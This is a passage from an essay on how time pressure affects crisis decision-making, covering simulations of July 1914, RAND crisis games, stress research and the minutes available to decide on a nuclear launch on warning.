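The Hermanns set up five states representing Austria-Hungary, Germany, Russia, France and Britain, and gave each one starting values for the INS formulas. No one played Serbia, although the dispute was about it. The Hermanns wrote an international history, statements of each state's domestic and foreign policy, and personality sketches of its leaders. They also rewrote diplomatic messages from 1914 to hide their origin.

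The Hermanns first had to decide whom the players should imitate. France's president, its prime minister and the political director of its foreign ministry were all away on the mission to Russia. The acting foreign minister was the minister of justice, who knew little about foreign affairs and relied on an official named Philippe Berthelot, so the Hermanns chose Berthelot. For Austria-Hungary they wanted someone as well as the foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold. They passed over the logical candidate, Emperor Franz Joseph, because he was old, was recovering from a serious illness and influenced decisions less than other officials did. They chose the chief of the general staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, partly because more material by and about him had survived.

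They then searched a small sample of writings for each man's personality traits, using categories from published personality questionnaires, and chose students with similar traits. No second coder checked the assessments of the leaders, and the Hermanns called the chosen traits "only tentative approximations". The matching was therefore rough, but it addressed a real problem, since a cautious student playing a reckless general could have changed the course of a run for reasons unrelated to the situation.

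Whether war breaks out is a weak test of such a replay when there are only two runs. If the chance of a general war in late July 1914 was one in two, a perfect replay would still end peacefully both times in a quarter of cases. Historians disagree about that chance, and some have held a conference on whether the war was improbable. So neither outcome would prove whether the simulation was right.

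The Hermanns wrote that two runs provided only enough data to illustrate what a larger programme might do, and they described the work as an examination of how to evaluate simulations, not as a direct validation of the INS. They doubted whether to publish it, but did so because the Navy's copies of their original 1963 report had run out, other writers had already discussed the runs, and nobody had carried out a fuller set.

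The players' messages offer more material for comparison than the games' endings do. The Hermanns coded the players' statements for hostility and for perceived capability, meaning how strong the players thought states were. The coders agreed well, with reliability scores of 0.82 for hostility and 0.83 for capability, where 1 is perfect. The Hermanns could then compare these results with the Stanford group's codings of the real documents.

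Dina Zinnes, Robert North and Howard Koch of the Stanford group had found in the real documents that leaders expressed perceptions of threat more often, and perceptions of capability less often, as the 1914 crisis went on. German leaders knew they could not win a war on two fronts. A successful replay would have to show players who doubted their own strength and went ahead anyway, which would be hard for any game to reproduce.

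The 1914 data also had weaknesses. In one test, they gave a significant result for the five powers, but the result lost its significance when Zinnes added Serbia, one of the two states that began the fighting. This makes the result a shaky standard for judging a simulation.

The Hermanns also asked the players to draw maps of their world, because the INS has no geography and the disguised messages did not mention any. They hoped the distances drawn between friendly and hostile states would show how the players saw those states' relations. The results were too ambiguous to use.

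### Whether the players knew what they were playing

Players who recognise July 1914 might be more careful because they know how it ended, or they might act out the war because they think the organisers expect it. After the game, the Hermanns therefore gave the players a list of historical situations and asked how closely each resembled the one they had just played. They chose situations that high school students had mentioned when trying out the material beforehand.

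The question was a poor test of whether players had seen through the disguise. Most players marked several situations, so someone who marked the First World War might have found the game just as similar to Hitler's ultimatum to Poland in 1939. The list may also have suggested the First World War to players who would not otherwise have thought of it. The Hermanns did not ask when players had noticed a likeness, although someone who noticed it in the last few minutes would have made most of their choices without it.

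Six of the nine messengers who carried notes between the teams in the two runs saw a similarity to the First World War when asked the same question. Some evidence suggests that in one run a messenger mentioned the parallel to several players near the end. The messengers had seen more of the notes than any one team, which suggests that the disguise hid the case better from people who had only one government's view. Each government in the real crisis also had only partial information.

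### Hostility between blocs

A simulation not designed to replay 1914 can still resemble it if hostility works the same way in both. Zinnes (1966) tested this idea in *A Comparison of Hostile Behavior of Decision-Makers in Simulate and Historical Data*, comparing Brody's runs on the spread of nuclear weapons with the 1914 documents of six states, this time including Serbia.

Zinnes's hypotheses concerned pairs of states. She tested whether leaders perceive more threat from states in the other bloc than from their own allies, and whether they express more hostility towards states they think are hostile to them. Brody's game had seven states, which form 42 pairs if A's attitude to B counts separately from B's attitude to A. Of these, 18 were within a bloc and 24 were between blocs. Zinnes could therefore test each hypothesis statistically on both cases, and she counted the game and 1914 as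 alike if the relationship was significant in both.

The main difficulty was measuring how much hostility one state expressed towards another. For the simulation, Brody's group had used an index devised by the psychologist Timothy Leary. The 1914 documents had not been coded for everything the index required, so Zinnes had to count the hostile statements in them instead. For 1914, this count supported nearly every hypothesis that the Leary index had supported in the simulation.

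The simulation's apparent success depends on the index. When Zinnes applied simple counts to the game as well, so that she measured it in much the same way as the historical data, the game's data generally failed to support the hypotheses. In the game, the counts were slightly negatively correlated with the Leary index, although both were supposed to measure hostility. She called the paradox inexplicable and said it needed further study.

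The hypotheses also overlapped. Dean Pruitt, a psychologist, pointed out to Zinnes that if states both perceive and express more hostility across bloc lines than within blocs, then perceived and expressed hostility will correlate almost automatically. Several confirmed hypotheses may therefore amount to one finding, that people are more hostile to the other side than to their own. Zinnes added that 1914 was a single case, perhaps an atypical one because it ended in war. She called her results "only suggestive".

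Neither the Hermanns' messages nor Zinnes's pairs show how quickly hostility builds. A year later, McClure, Zinnes and Zinnes (1967), in *Hostility in Diplomatic Communications*, proposed a model of the 38 days before the general war that does involve sequence. They assumed that the hostility a leader perceives at any step depends only on two things, the hostility perceived just before and the hostility of the messages that have just arrived:

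perceived hostility now = a function of (perceived hostility at the last step, hostility of the latest messages)

Mathematicians call such a process Markovian, which means that the past matters only through the present state. Under this assumption, the quiet first weeks of July would offer no lasting protection. A government could pass from calm to alarm in a few exchanges, and would do so sooner if the messages came faster. The assumption leaves out a good deal, including what leaders remembered about earlier Balkan crises, but it describes how faster communication could speed up a crisis even if no single message became more hostile.

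### What leaders wrote about time and choice

Ole Holsti, a member of the Stanford group, studied time pressure directly in *The 1914 Case* (1965), using documents that leaders and senior officials in Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia had written for one another. He expected that as stress grew, they would see time as more important to their decisions and think more about the immediate future than the distant one. He also asked how they saw the options open to themselves, their allies and their enemies, and how the flow of messages changed.

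Historians know these documents unusually well. After the war, new governments in Germany, Austria and Russia published the papers of the governments they had replaced, partly to discredit those governments, and Britain and France felt obliged to publish theirs. Zinnes found two large gaps in the record. A fifty-year rule still kept some British papers closed, and almost no Serbian documents were available. Governments had also chosen what to publish while they were arguing over who was to blame for the war.

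Holsti split the crisis into twelve periods with roughly equal amounts of documentation. Because traffic was heaviest at the end, the early periods are longer. For each period he calculated how often writers treated time as a factor in their decisions, adjusted for volume. He then compared the periods up to 28 July with those from 29 July to 4 August, using a rank-based test.

Suppose the test compares seven periods before the dividing line with five after it, which makes 35 pairs of an early period with a late one. The statistic, U, is the number of pairs in which the early period has the higher score. If U is 0, every late period scored higher than every early one. If the dates made no difference, this would happen by chance once in 792 times.

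Time pressure became a more common theme as war approached. The test cannot show why, because it would give the same result for anything else that increased through July. Neighbouring periods also influence each other, so they are weaker evidence than twelve independent observations would be. Part of the increase reflected reality, since the leaders did have less time.

The leaders' own words show more clearly whether they judged their time accurately. In the early weeks many of them underestimated the danger. Sir Arthur Nicolson at the British Foreign Office expected the crisis to pass. As late as 28 July the Kaiser wrote that Vienna had won a great moral victory and that every reason for war had gone.

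Some of the later alarm was exaggerated, and two words added by the Tsar led the Kaiser to see a deadline that hardly existed. On 25 July the Tsar approved a plan to mobilise four military districts and the Black Sea fleet if necessary, and added "and Baltic" by hand. None of his ministers pointed out that mobilising the Baltic fleet would be a hostile act towards Germany. The Russian fleet there was no match for the German navy, but the Kaiser wrote that its torpedo boats could reach and close the straits out of the Baltic within sixteen hours. He rejected his chancellor's plea to leave the German fleet in Norway and ordered it home.

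Holsti thought this mattered for nuclear strategy. Some strategists hoped that a state whose weapons could survive an attack would feel free to wait before retaliating. In 1914 no state could destroy an opponent's ability to retaliate with one quick strike, yet in the last week of the crisis leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could and intended to. Holsti concluded that leaders must not only be able to wait but also believe that waiting is to their advantage and that the other side sees an advantage in waiting too.

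### "Then I must mobilize too!"

Leaders saw few options for themselves, but they often wrote as if their enemies still had plenty. When the Tsar warned the Kaiser that Russia might have to take measures that would lead to war, the Kaiser wrote in the margin that he would then have to mobilise too, and that the Tsar was responsible. He told the Tsar that the Tsar could still avert disaster. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, wrote that mediation could begin if only Germany would "press the button". The Kaiser thought Grey could calm things at once with a serious word to St Petersburg and Paris.

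Officials made similar excuses for their allies. British officials wrote in one document that France did not want to join the war but its alliance obliged it to. German officials wrote that Austria-Hungary had to enforce its demands to remain a great power.

A leader who says "I have no choice, only you can stop this" may be trying to make the other side give way, a tactic that Schelling had analysed as commitment. Holsti checked for this in two ways. He compared the documents that circulated only within a government with the whole collection, and his findings hardly changed. He also looked at what military leaders did, and concluded that neither monarch was merely bluffing.

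Russia's foreign minister pressed the hesitant Tsar into ordering general mobilisation, then telephoned the general responsible, told him he could now smash his telephone, and advised him to disappear for the rest of the day. In Berlin, while the chancellor was urging Vienna to accept mediation, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, wired Vienna to mobilise at once against Russia. Conrad, his Austro-Hungarian counterpart, arranged for mobilisation to begin a day early in case his emperor changed his mind. All three were trying to prevent anyone from using the remaining time to reconsider.

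Ready-made plans also narrowed the choice. The Russian generals opposed mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone because they had no plan for it. When the Kaiser suggested at the last minute that Germany should attack only in the east, Moltke told him that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. In 1913, Germany's staff had stopped maintaining its plan for a large eastern deployment. In this reflexive situation, planning had saved the generals time but removed the options that the monarchs now wanted.

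Holsti's evidence supports the view that leaders felt rushed and trapped. His coders agreed well, with a reliability of 0.87 in one of the codings, but the documents record only what people wrote, so they can't show how leaders would have acted with another week. He was careful about how much he concluded from one case. He acknowledged that Abel's view, that governments decide on war long before the fighting starts, tended to contradict his hypotheses. He also left open how many messages amount to an "overload", which is a problem for his hypotheses about communication.

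### A contrast with October 1962

Holsti and his colleagues were already preparing a study of the Cuban missile crisis. Holsti later examined that crisis, too, in terms of time pressure and policy options. The comparison with July 1914 is attractive because both crises involved great powers, high threat and little time, but only the 1914 crisis ended in war.

After a week of secret discussion in October 1962, the American leadership's first public move was a blockade. A blockade takes effect gradually, and the side that imposes it can tighten it later. Khrushchev could respond by keeping his ships away from the line, and most of those carrying weapons turned back. When the tanker Bucharest reached the blockade on 25 October, Kennedy let it pass. In July 1914, Russia's general mobilisation left Germany's generals much less room to wait, because their plan depended on defeating France before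 Russia was ready.

The later part of the Cuban crisis was much more hurried. On the evening of 27 October, after a missile shot down an American U-2 over Cuba, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that Washington needed a commitment by the next day. The Soviets had little more time than Russia had been given on 31 July 1914, and they accepted. Kennedy had also offered a promise not to invade Cuba and a private assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey. In its note of 31 July, Germany had offered Russia only that Germany would not mobilise.

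*Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* (Winter, 2003) reviewed studies of British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents from 1914. Writers played up themes of power and domination when reporting the other side's statements and played them down when reporting their own side's. This made each side appear more threatening to the other than its words warranted, and the distortion grew as the crisis continued. Winter contrasts this with American and Soviet newspapers from the Cuban crisis.

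Two cases cannot establish that time made the difference. In 1962 both leaders knew that a war could be nuclear, two governments made most of the decisions, and no ally was already shelling a neighbour's capital. Scholars also chose the two crises knowing how each had ended. Holsti still gave a practical reason to take 1914 seriously. He argued that if only one crisis in ten resembled it, a social scientist might reject the hypotheses, but in the nuclear age even one failure would be too many.

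### Whether haste caused the war

Levy and Vasquez's *The Outbreak of the First World War* describes a long argument between two broad views. Supporters of the "slide to war" view hold that leaders lost control in the last few days, and point to the gap between most governments' fairly limited aims and the catastrophe that followed. Supporters of what the historian Samuel Williamson calls the "German paradigm" hold that Germany was the key actor, and that its leaders feared Russia's growing power and chose to fight before Russia became too strong.

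If the second view is right, the haste of late July came from decisions that leaders had already made. The strongest evidence is that Vienna kept turning down chances to slow down. Russia decided to ask for more time for Serbia to answer the ultimatum, but the deadline did not change. On 24 July Grey proposed that the four powers not directly involved should mediate. The Kaiser suggested that Austrian troops halt in Belgrade and wait for Serbia to carry out its promises. On 29 July the German chancellor hinted strongly that Vienna should talk to St Petersburg. Vienna accepted none of these proposals in time.

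According to Zagare, Russia's leaders also generally understood that full mobilisation would probably lead to war with Germany. That makes it hard to say that they stumbled into the war through ignorance of the timetables.

Zagare's explanation lies between the two views. He models the crisis as a game between a Challenger (Austria-Hungary and Germany) and a Defender (Russia and France). The Challenger either accepts things as they are or demands a change. If it demands a change, the Defender can concede, respond in kind or escalate. The Challenger can then step back or escalate. If it escalates and the Defender has not yet done so, the Defender decides whether to escalate too. A general war follows only if both sides escalate. If the Defender responds in kind and the Challenger goes no further, the conflict stays limited.

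In this game, Austria-Hungary moved first by shelling Belgrade, and Russia responded in kind with a partial mobilisation. Germany's foreign secretary had told the French and British ambassadors on 27 July that Germany would not mobilise if Russia mobilised only against Austria-Hungary, so a limited conflict was still possible on 29 July. The critical choice was Vienna's decision to go on. Zagare concludes that general war broke out because Austria-Hungary and Germany both believed that Russia would stand aside in the end. He regards the war as in some sense unintended, but not accidental.

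This account explains the war without relying on time pressure. Its game specifies the order of moves but not how long they take, so the players would reach the same result if each move took a month. The account is weaker on the days when time may have mattered most. Zagare treats each alliance as one player for simplicity, and admits that this fits less well after 29 July, when Berlin began to think Russian intervention much more likely than Vienna did. From then on, part of the German government was trying to restrain Austria-Hungary, but it had only two days before Russia's general mobilisation led to the German ultimatum. Another week might have let the chancellor prevail, but it might equally have let Conrad finish mobilising.

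Levy and Vasquez ask why war came in 1914 and not in 1905, 1908–1909, 1911 or 1912–1913, when alliances, rivalries and calls for preventive war were already present. At least one of those earlier crises also had a short deadline. In March 1909 Germany demanded a prompt answer from Russia over Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia, and Russia, still weak after its defeat by Japan, gave in. In 1914 Russia was stronger and did not want to back down again. Short deadlines alone therefore cannot explain why war came in 1914 and not in 1909.

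Some leaders in 1914 also felt time pressure over a period of years. Conrad said that war would have been "a game with open cards" in 1908–1909, that the chances had favoured Austria-Hungary in 1912–1913, and that it was now a sheer gamble. His decision time, in the sense used here, was long, but he believed that every year of it made his position worse. A mediator could have offered the Tsar or the German chancellor a few more days, but for someone who thought like Conrad, more delay would have added to the problem.

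Haste therefore probably did not cause the war on its own. Vienna had decided on a confrontation in early July, when it was in no hurry, and Berlin had agreed to support it. At the end, haste seems to have made it harder for people who had begun to doubt those decisions to reverse them before the generals acted. The documents only partly support this, because they cannot show what the doubters would have done with more time.

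Levy and Vasquez note that 1914 has shaped many theories of conflict and that scholars then use it to test the same theories. This caution applies to all the political science in this debate. Many ideas about ultimatums and runaway mobilisation came from July 1914, so evidence for them from its documents, or from a game built on those documents, is weaker than evidence from a crisis that played no part in forming them.

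## Do the laboratory findings hold for real decision-makers?

The players in these experiments were students and petty officers, with no real cities or elections at stake. Their behavior under pressure is evidence about presidents and ministers only if the same causes are at work in governments. Several researchers tried to check this by comparing games with past crises, collecting experiments on stress, or scoring government records.

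### What players lack

The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, ran three free-form games about European crises set in the years 1966 to 1969. Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, compared the players' behaviour with what governments had done. The well-informed participants included Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, and James Schlesinger, who became Secretary of Defense. Even so, Averch and Lavin thought that such games predicted poorly and were a doubtful basis for conclusions about crises.

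One of their reasons was that no game reproduces the emotions of a real crisis. Another was that a team's decision in a game takes effect once it is made, whereas officials can delay, divert or quietly undercut even a president's orders. A third was that game design cannot make up for the role of surprise in real life. Players in a crisis game expect a crisis, even if they don't know which one. The American officials who learned of the North Korean attack in June 1950 were not expecting an emergency that weekend. Experiments therefore probably understate the effect of surprise.

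Simulated crises can arouse real emotions. Margaret Hermann studied 163 Navy petty officers who played in eleven runs of the INS. According to Shapiro and Gilbert's review, she found that anxiety, fear, frustration, hostility and tension rose as the threat grew and the available time shrank. The players who felt these emotions most also worked hardest at the problem, writing more messages and holding more conferences.

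It is less clear whether officials would react as strongly. Sidney Verba, a political scientist, argued in 1961 that foreign policy-making restrains irrational behaviour more than domestic politics does. Shapiro and Gilbert replied that he had offered impressions rather than systematic evidence. But they admitted that nobody had shown that experienced, cool-headed officials lose their ability to reason the way laboratory subjects do.

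Age and experience could also change how quickly people decide. In a study by Taylor, 79 participants made a simulated business decision. Older people asked for more information and took longer, while people who had supervised more employees decided faster. The older and more experienced participants were also less confident of their decisions and more willing to change them. A president's advisers are usually both older and more experienced than a petty officer, so the two effects on speed would work in opposite directions, and the net result is hard to guess.

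### When the rules produce the result

Thorson (1974), in *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project*, distinguished two ways in which a simulation can match the world. The weaker match requires only that the same inputs lead to the same outputs, while the stronger also requires the simulation to pass through corresponding internal states. Thorson argued that researchers had mainly tested the Inter-Nation Simulation for the weaker match, and that anyone using it to choose policies would probably need at least the stronger.

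Players in a simulation can make the same decision as a real government for different reasons, which matters when studying time pressure. Suppose both attack when they have only a day to respond. The players attack because the game ends that afternoon, and the government attacks because its war plan will fail if the enemy mobilises first. An extra day would change the players' decision but not the government's, so the game's result would be no reason to lengthen real deadlines.

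Thorson also objected to one of Charles Hermann's tests of a good simulation, that repeated runs with the same starting conditions should end in much the same way. Luck may play a large part in real crises, as Verba had pointed out in *Simulation, Reality, and Theory in International Relations* (1964), and if it does, a simulation that always ended the same way would be wrong. For experiments on haste, the spread of the results may matter as much as the average. A short deadline could make a rare disaster more likely without changing the typical choice, and researchers would rarely detect this in eleven runs.

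The rules of the RAND games encouraged the players to use force. The American and Soviet teams (BLUE and RED) could communicate only through formal notes and "hot-line" messages, which the control team screened. They had no ambassadors to sound out the other side in private. As a result, waiting or sending a diplomatic note without a military move looked weak.

The control team also played every other country. In the game set on Europe's southern flank, BLUE heard nothing from an important third country, while RED learned that the same country was wavering. RED then told the control team it was willing to accept BLUE's terms for negotiation. The control team changed the third country's behaviour so that the exercise could continue. Averch and Lavin considered this legitimate, since a game that ends early teaches little. But because of this change, the length of the simulated crisis is no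 evidence of how long a real one would last.

### Game time and calendar time

A free-form game fits days of crisis into hours of play because the control team moves the calendar forward after each round of plans. An hour of discussion doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of time in the scenario.

Suppose a game has six moves, each covering two days of the crisis, and a team has one hour for each move. The crisis lasts twelve days, and the team has six hours to think. If the organisers had made each move cover six hours instead, the same six decisions would have produced a crisis of a day and a half. A report that a game "reached war in twelve days" therefore reflects the calendar the organisers chose. How much players escalate from one move to the next is better evidence because it does not depend on that calendar.

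Leaders spend much less time deliberating than they have to decide, so the gap between the players' one hour and the two days does not mean the players had to rush. A player with a free hour may even have more time to deliberate than a leader does. But the player loses what happens between meetings, when staff check reports, allies call and a doubtful adviser comes back with a better argument.

RAND changed its schedule twice to deal with this. The first game, set on NATO's northern flank, was played on two successive afternoons. Its five-person teams had roughly an hour to agree on their plans, but they could not settle their differences, and the team leaders were reluctant to force a decision. The second game, about Berlin and the central front, took five mornings, but players still lacked time for research and for consulting people outside the game. In the third, the two sides met on alternate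 mornings over two weeks, so each could study the other's move before replying. Averch and Lavin found this arrangement the most satisfying, but they could not say how the extra time affected the players' choices because the games also differed in their settings, team structures and rules.

In the central front game, both teams wrote plans for a coming period, and the control team then worked out the results. Players thought it unrealistic to be bound by these plans if the calendar moved forward by more than a little, because a real government revises its plans almost continuously as news arrives. A long jump in the calendar makes a crisis resemble Hermann's reflexive situation, in which people carry out a plan without reconsidering it, so part of the haste in a game comes from these jumps.

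Averch and Lavin asked whether violence rose faster and further in the games than it would in reality. They were undecided about how far it would rise, because both superpowers had so much at stake in Europe that a real crisis there might also become very violent. They thought a real crisis might well escalate much more slowly, since the speed depends on how many options, especially diplomatic ones, leaders have at each level of violence. The players had few such options. BLUE tended to apply too little pressure at first. When RED matched each step, BLUE concluded that small steps were useless and made a large one without testing RED's intentions again.

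Real crises had been calmer than the games. The Soviet Union had never persisted in a crisis as long as RED did, and matching the other side's every move was more common in the games than in history. In October 1962, for instance, Moscow did not respond to American pressure over Cuba by putting pressure on Berlin. But Averch and Lavin thought that a narrow focus, compressed time and a failure to examine alternatives were often just as typical of real crises.

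Real governments also have ways of adapting to a short deadline that a small team of players lacks. Phillips and Rimkunas (1978), in *Crisis Warning*, a study for the Pentagon's research agency, described the American process as generally the same whether a decision had to come within hours, days or months. The president and his advisers ask for information and recommendations from as many levels of staff as time permits. On this description, a shorter deadline means fewer layers of advice. Havron and Blanton (1977), in *Simulation for Crisis Management*, wrote that urgent reports skip the usual summaries and go straight to the main watch centres and the White House. This saves time but leaves people at the top to sort through rawer information.

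Havron and Blanton wanted to simulate parts of this real organisation, using its own procedures, and to judge them by more than how fast they responded. Their proposal would have answered many of the objections to the INS. But they expected practical problems, because the crisis staff had few people to spare and the system was on duty around the clock, so nobody could feed invented emergencies into it.

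### What stress does to a choice

Experiments on stress measure effects much more precisely than crisis simulations do, and they do not depend on a make-believe world. In one that Shapiro and Gilbert cite, Mackworth and Mackworth (1958) kept the available time fixed and gave people five times as many decisions to make. Errors rose fifteenfold, so the chance of getting any one decision wrong roughly tripled. In another, people choosing words under time pressure made the kind of associative errors by which psychologists at the time distinguished people with schizophrenia from others.

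These laboratory tasks have correct answers, and the people doing them know what the options are. Shapiro and Gilbert illustrate the problem with a 1968 experiment on risk by Lieblich. Fifty students chose between bets on playing cards, in some conditions while receiving electric shocks, and they chose riskier bets under stress. But every bet came with its odds and its payoff, while a president has to find the options and guess at their consequences. This difference is a bigger problem than the use of electric shocks, since stress may feel much the same whatever causes it.

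In two experiments and a field study of emergency medical services, people under stress overestimated how much time had passed. Shapiro and Gilbert describe a vicious circle in which a short deadline causes stress, which makes the remaining time seem even shorter, which adds to the stress. The overestimation is one of the few effects in their review with support from outside the laboratory, although a cabinet may have days to act where an ambulance crew has minutes.

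The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann gave the best-known account of panicky choice in *Decision Making* (1977). They considered people who see serious risks in every option but hope that a better one exists. If these people believe they have enough time, they search carefully and weigh what they find. If they believe time is running out, they search frantically, swing between options and seize on whatever seems to promise quick relief, a state Janis and Mann called hypervigilance. People who have given up hope of a better option put the decision off or leave it to someone else.

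In this account, whether a person chooses carefully or panics depends more on how much time they believe is left than on the actual number of hours. This agrees with the laboratory evidence that people misjudge time under stress. It also suggests that a leader can panic with a day to spare or stay careful with an hour left, which would make any statistical link between measured time and decision quality look weaker than it is.

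### Where pressure begins to do harm

Many psychologists think some pressure helps performance. Without it, people are bored or careless. As pressure increases they concentrate, but beyond a certain point their performance breaks down. A graph of performance against stress would look like an upside-down U. Shapiro and Gilbert found fairly wide agreement on this shape for both individuals and groups, though in at least one study even mild stress made people perform worse.

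Time pressure specifically can have this effect. One experiment varied what groups were told about the time remaining, and the groups completed the most work under medium pressure. The researchers counted operations but did not measure their quality, so the groups may only have been working faster. In another experiment, groups solved problems more effectively when their instructions stressed speed rather than quality.

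No one could say at what level of stress performance began to decline. Shapiro and Gilbert blamed the confusion partly on researchers' failure to agree on what counts as low, moderate or high stress. If "moderate" simply means the level at which people still do well, no evidence can disprove the curve relating stress to performance, and no one can use it to predict when performance will decline.

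Streufert and colleagues gave groups in a military simulation between two and twenty-five new facts in each decision period. The groups were best at linking their decisions into a strategy when they received ten to twelve facts, and made more isolated choices when they received more. Direct retaliation, meaning responses to the other side that were not part of a plan, kept rising even past that point. This is disturbing for a fast crisis, because an overloaded government may keep responding to its opponent after it has stopped planning ahead.

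Shapiro and Gilbert assumed that a foreign policy crisis lies on the harmful side of the curve, where more stress makes people perform worse. They may be right about a crisis that lasts half an hour. But nobody had measured how much stress people feel in a week-long crisis, or the level at which it becomes harmful, and the pressure might well have helped them think more clearly.

### Scoring the records of real crises

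In *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (1977), the psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock looked for simpler thinking in diplomatic messages from five real crises. They scored each message on a scale that ran from seeing only one side of a question to recognising several points of view and relating them to one another. Messages were significantly less complex in the two crises that ended in war (1914 and 1950) than in the three that did not (Morocco in 1911, Berlin in 1948 and Cuba in 1962). As the crises approached their climax, complexity fell in 1914 and rose in 1962.

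The blunter messages in the crises that ended in war fit the laboratory finding that people under stress lose some of their capacity for abstract thought, but they do not show that haste was responsible. Leaders who have already chosen war may write blunt messages because they have nothing left to bargain over. The messages, though many, also come from only five crises. If each crisis counts as one observation, a perfect separation of the two wars from the three settlements would occur by chance one time in ten. One of the five is the 1914 crisis, which Ole Holsti also used in his work on time pressure, so the two results are not independent support.

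Gregory Herek, Irving Janis and Paul Huth asked whether a careful process leads to a better result, a question Hermann's experiments had left open. Their *Decision Making During International Crises* (1987) covered American decisions in 19 crises after the Second World War. They used published accounts to count up to seven faults in each, such as considering too few options, ignoring the risks of the favoured one, searching poorly for information and making no contingency plans. Independent experts rated how the crises had turned out.

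More faults were associated with worse outcomes for American interests and with greater international conflict. Both correlations were a little over 0.6, which is large for research on governments. At that size, the number of faults accounts statistically for somewhat more than a third of the variation in outcomes. But with only 19 cases the estimates are imprecise, and the true correlations could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

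Hindsight could account for some of the link. The count of faults relied on historians' accounts, and historians look for blunders when a policy has failed and tend to praise the deliberations when it has succeeded. David Welch, a political scientist, argued in 1989 that fuller evidence on the Cuban missile crisis revealed more faults than Herek and colleagues had counted. They rejected his reassessment. That crisis was the most thoroughly documented case in the sample, so the dispute gives reason to doubt the scores for the others.

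Measuring the situation in a real crisis is no easier than measuring the process. Phillips and Rimkunas ranked the State Department, the Defense Department and the CIA by how much threat each perceived in a series of crises and how each judged the decision time on the first day. This comparison assumes that agencies of the same government can judge the same deadline differently. A survey of State Department officials, reported by Shapiro and Gilbert, found that they did not distinguish between threats to themselves, to their department and to the country. A researcher who records one value for threat and one for time is therefore choosing whose perceptions to count.

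### Which effects appear outside the laboratory

The sense of being hurried is the finding with the broadest support. Laboratory subjects and emergency workers overestimated how much time had passed, and the leaders of 1914 wrote more and more about time as war approached. The evidence comes from different people, tasks and measures, although the leaders of 1914 really were running out of time.

Real crises also show the narrowing of the decision-making group that occurred in Hermann's simulation. Glenn Paige compared the American decisions on Korea in 1950 and Cuba in 1962 and found that the longer a crisis went on, the more leaders consulted people outside the inner group. These are only two cases, but Phillips and Rimkunas likewise describe a government that consults as many of its levels as time permits.

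The evidence conflicts on whether decision-makers consider more options when they have more time. Shapiro and Gilbert report that in Hermann's later analysis of his simulation, which separated threat, time and surprise, players with high threat and short time came up with more alternatives. Players with more time came up with fewer because they used it for other parts of the decision. Paige's comparison and several general reviews suggest the opposite, that leaders consider more options when they have longer. It seems safest to treat Hermann's result on time as an effect of the game until someone finds it in a real government. Players with a budget of invented resources may quickly produce options that a real staff would need days to work out.

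Surprise has more consistent effects. Hermann's players thought of more alternatives when they had anticipated the situation, and Shapiro and Gilbert cite a separate 1961 study with the same result. Games probably understate surprise, so the difference could be larger in real crises. Preparation may therefore add options, though a ready-made plan can also rule options out, as the German and Russian plans did in 1914.

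Two other effects have been shown only in experiments and games. One is that people make more errors as time gets shorter. Researchers can hardly look for this in a real crisis because nobody knows the correct answer. The other is that moderate time pressure helps. This may well be true in governments too, but none of these studies of real crises tested it.

Most of the evidence that less time makes for a worse decision process comes from laboratories. The evidence that a worse process goes with a worse outcome comes from Herek and colleagues' study of 19 American crises, which did not separate the effect of time. None of these studies followed the same decisions from a short deadline to an outcome.

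## Missile warning: deciding in minutes

A nuclear missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine off the coast may take fifteen minutes or less. Hermann rated the detection of such an attack as leaving less time to decide than even Korea or Cuba. Much of the laboratory evidence on haste comes from tasks that last minutes, so it fits this case better than it fits a week of cabinet meetings.

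The deadline exists because land-based missiles stand in fixed silos whose positions the other side knows. A president who wants to use them after an attack has begun must give the order before the warheads land, which strategists call launch on warning. Decision time in Hermann's sense ends when the warheads land, because the silos may then be destroyed and the president faces a different decision, about what to do with the remaining forces.

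The United States also keeps missiles on submarines at sea, which are hard to find, so a president could let the deadline pass and still retaliate. The pressure to choose within minutes therefore depends on how much a government wants to avoid losing its silo-based missiles, and on whether it fears that the first warheads will kill its leaders or cut their communications with its forces.

### Where the half hour goes

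Satellites detect the heat of the rising missiles, and officers at a warning centre judge whether the signal is real. Staff then find the president and set up a conference call, in which a senior officer describes the attack and the possible responses. Once the president has chosen, staff check that the order really comes from the president and send it to the crews, who launch the missiles. The missiles still need a little time to fly clear of their silos. So

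time to choose = flight time − time to detect, assess, reach the president and brief − time to send the order, launch and get clear

Governments keep the details secret. The minutes in this example are round numbers, roughly in line with what former officials have described.

| Step | Minutes | Minutes since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the missiles | 1 | 1 |
| Officers assess the warning | 3 | 4 |
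| Staff reach the president and set up the call | 4 | 8 |
| An officer briefs the president | 3 | 11 |
| The president chooses | 12 | 23 |
| Staff check and send the order, and crews launch | 5 | 28 |
| The missiles get clear of their silos | 2 | 30 |

Everything except the choice itself takes eighteen minutes, which leaves the president twelve minutes to decide. If the president is asleep or in a car, and staff need four more minutes to set up the call, eight are left. Ground radars provide a second kind of evidence, but they cannot detect the warheads until they rise above the horizon, perhaps fourteen minutes after launch. A president who waits for the radars then has nine minutes to decide.

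For a submarine missile that arrives in fifteen minutes, the formula gives minus three minutes. No president could launch the silo missiles before they were hit without skipping a step, and the easiest steps to skip are the assessment and the briefing. Real staffs would overlap some steps, but then the president would start to choose before staff had finished checking.

Former officials remember presidents having less than twelve minutes to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. Robert Gates, who served on the White House staff under Jimmy Carter, put the time at three to seven minutes.

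Some governments have tried to save time by taking the president out of the sequence. Under pre-delegation, lower-level commanders may use nuclear weapons on their own authority in carefully defined circumstances. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers (2017) give three reasons why policymakers considered this and sometimes adopted it: the speed of a nuclear attack, the surprise an attacker could achieve, and the specialised nature of the technology. In the example, leaving out the call and the briefing would save seven minutes and move the submarine case from minus three minutes to plus four. But it would also give the decision to more people, each of whom could misread a warning and would know little about the diplomacy of the day.

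### Three false alarms

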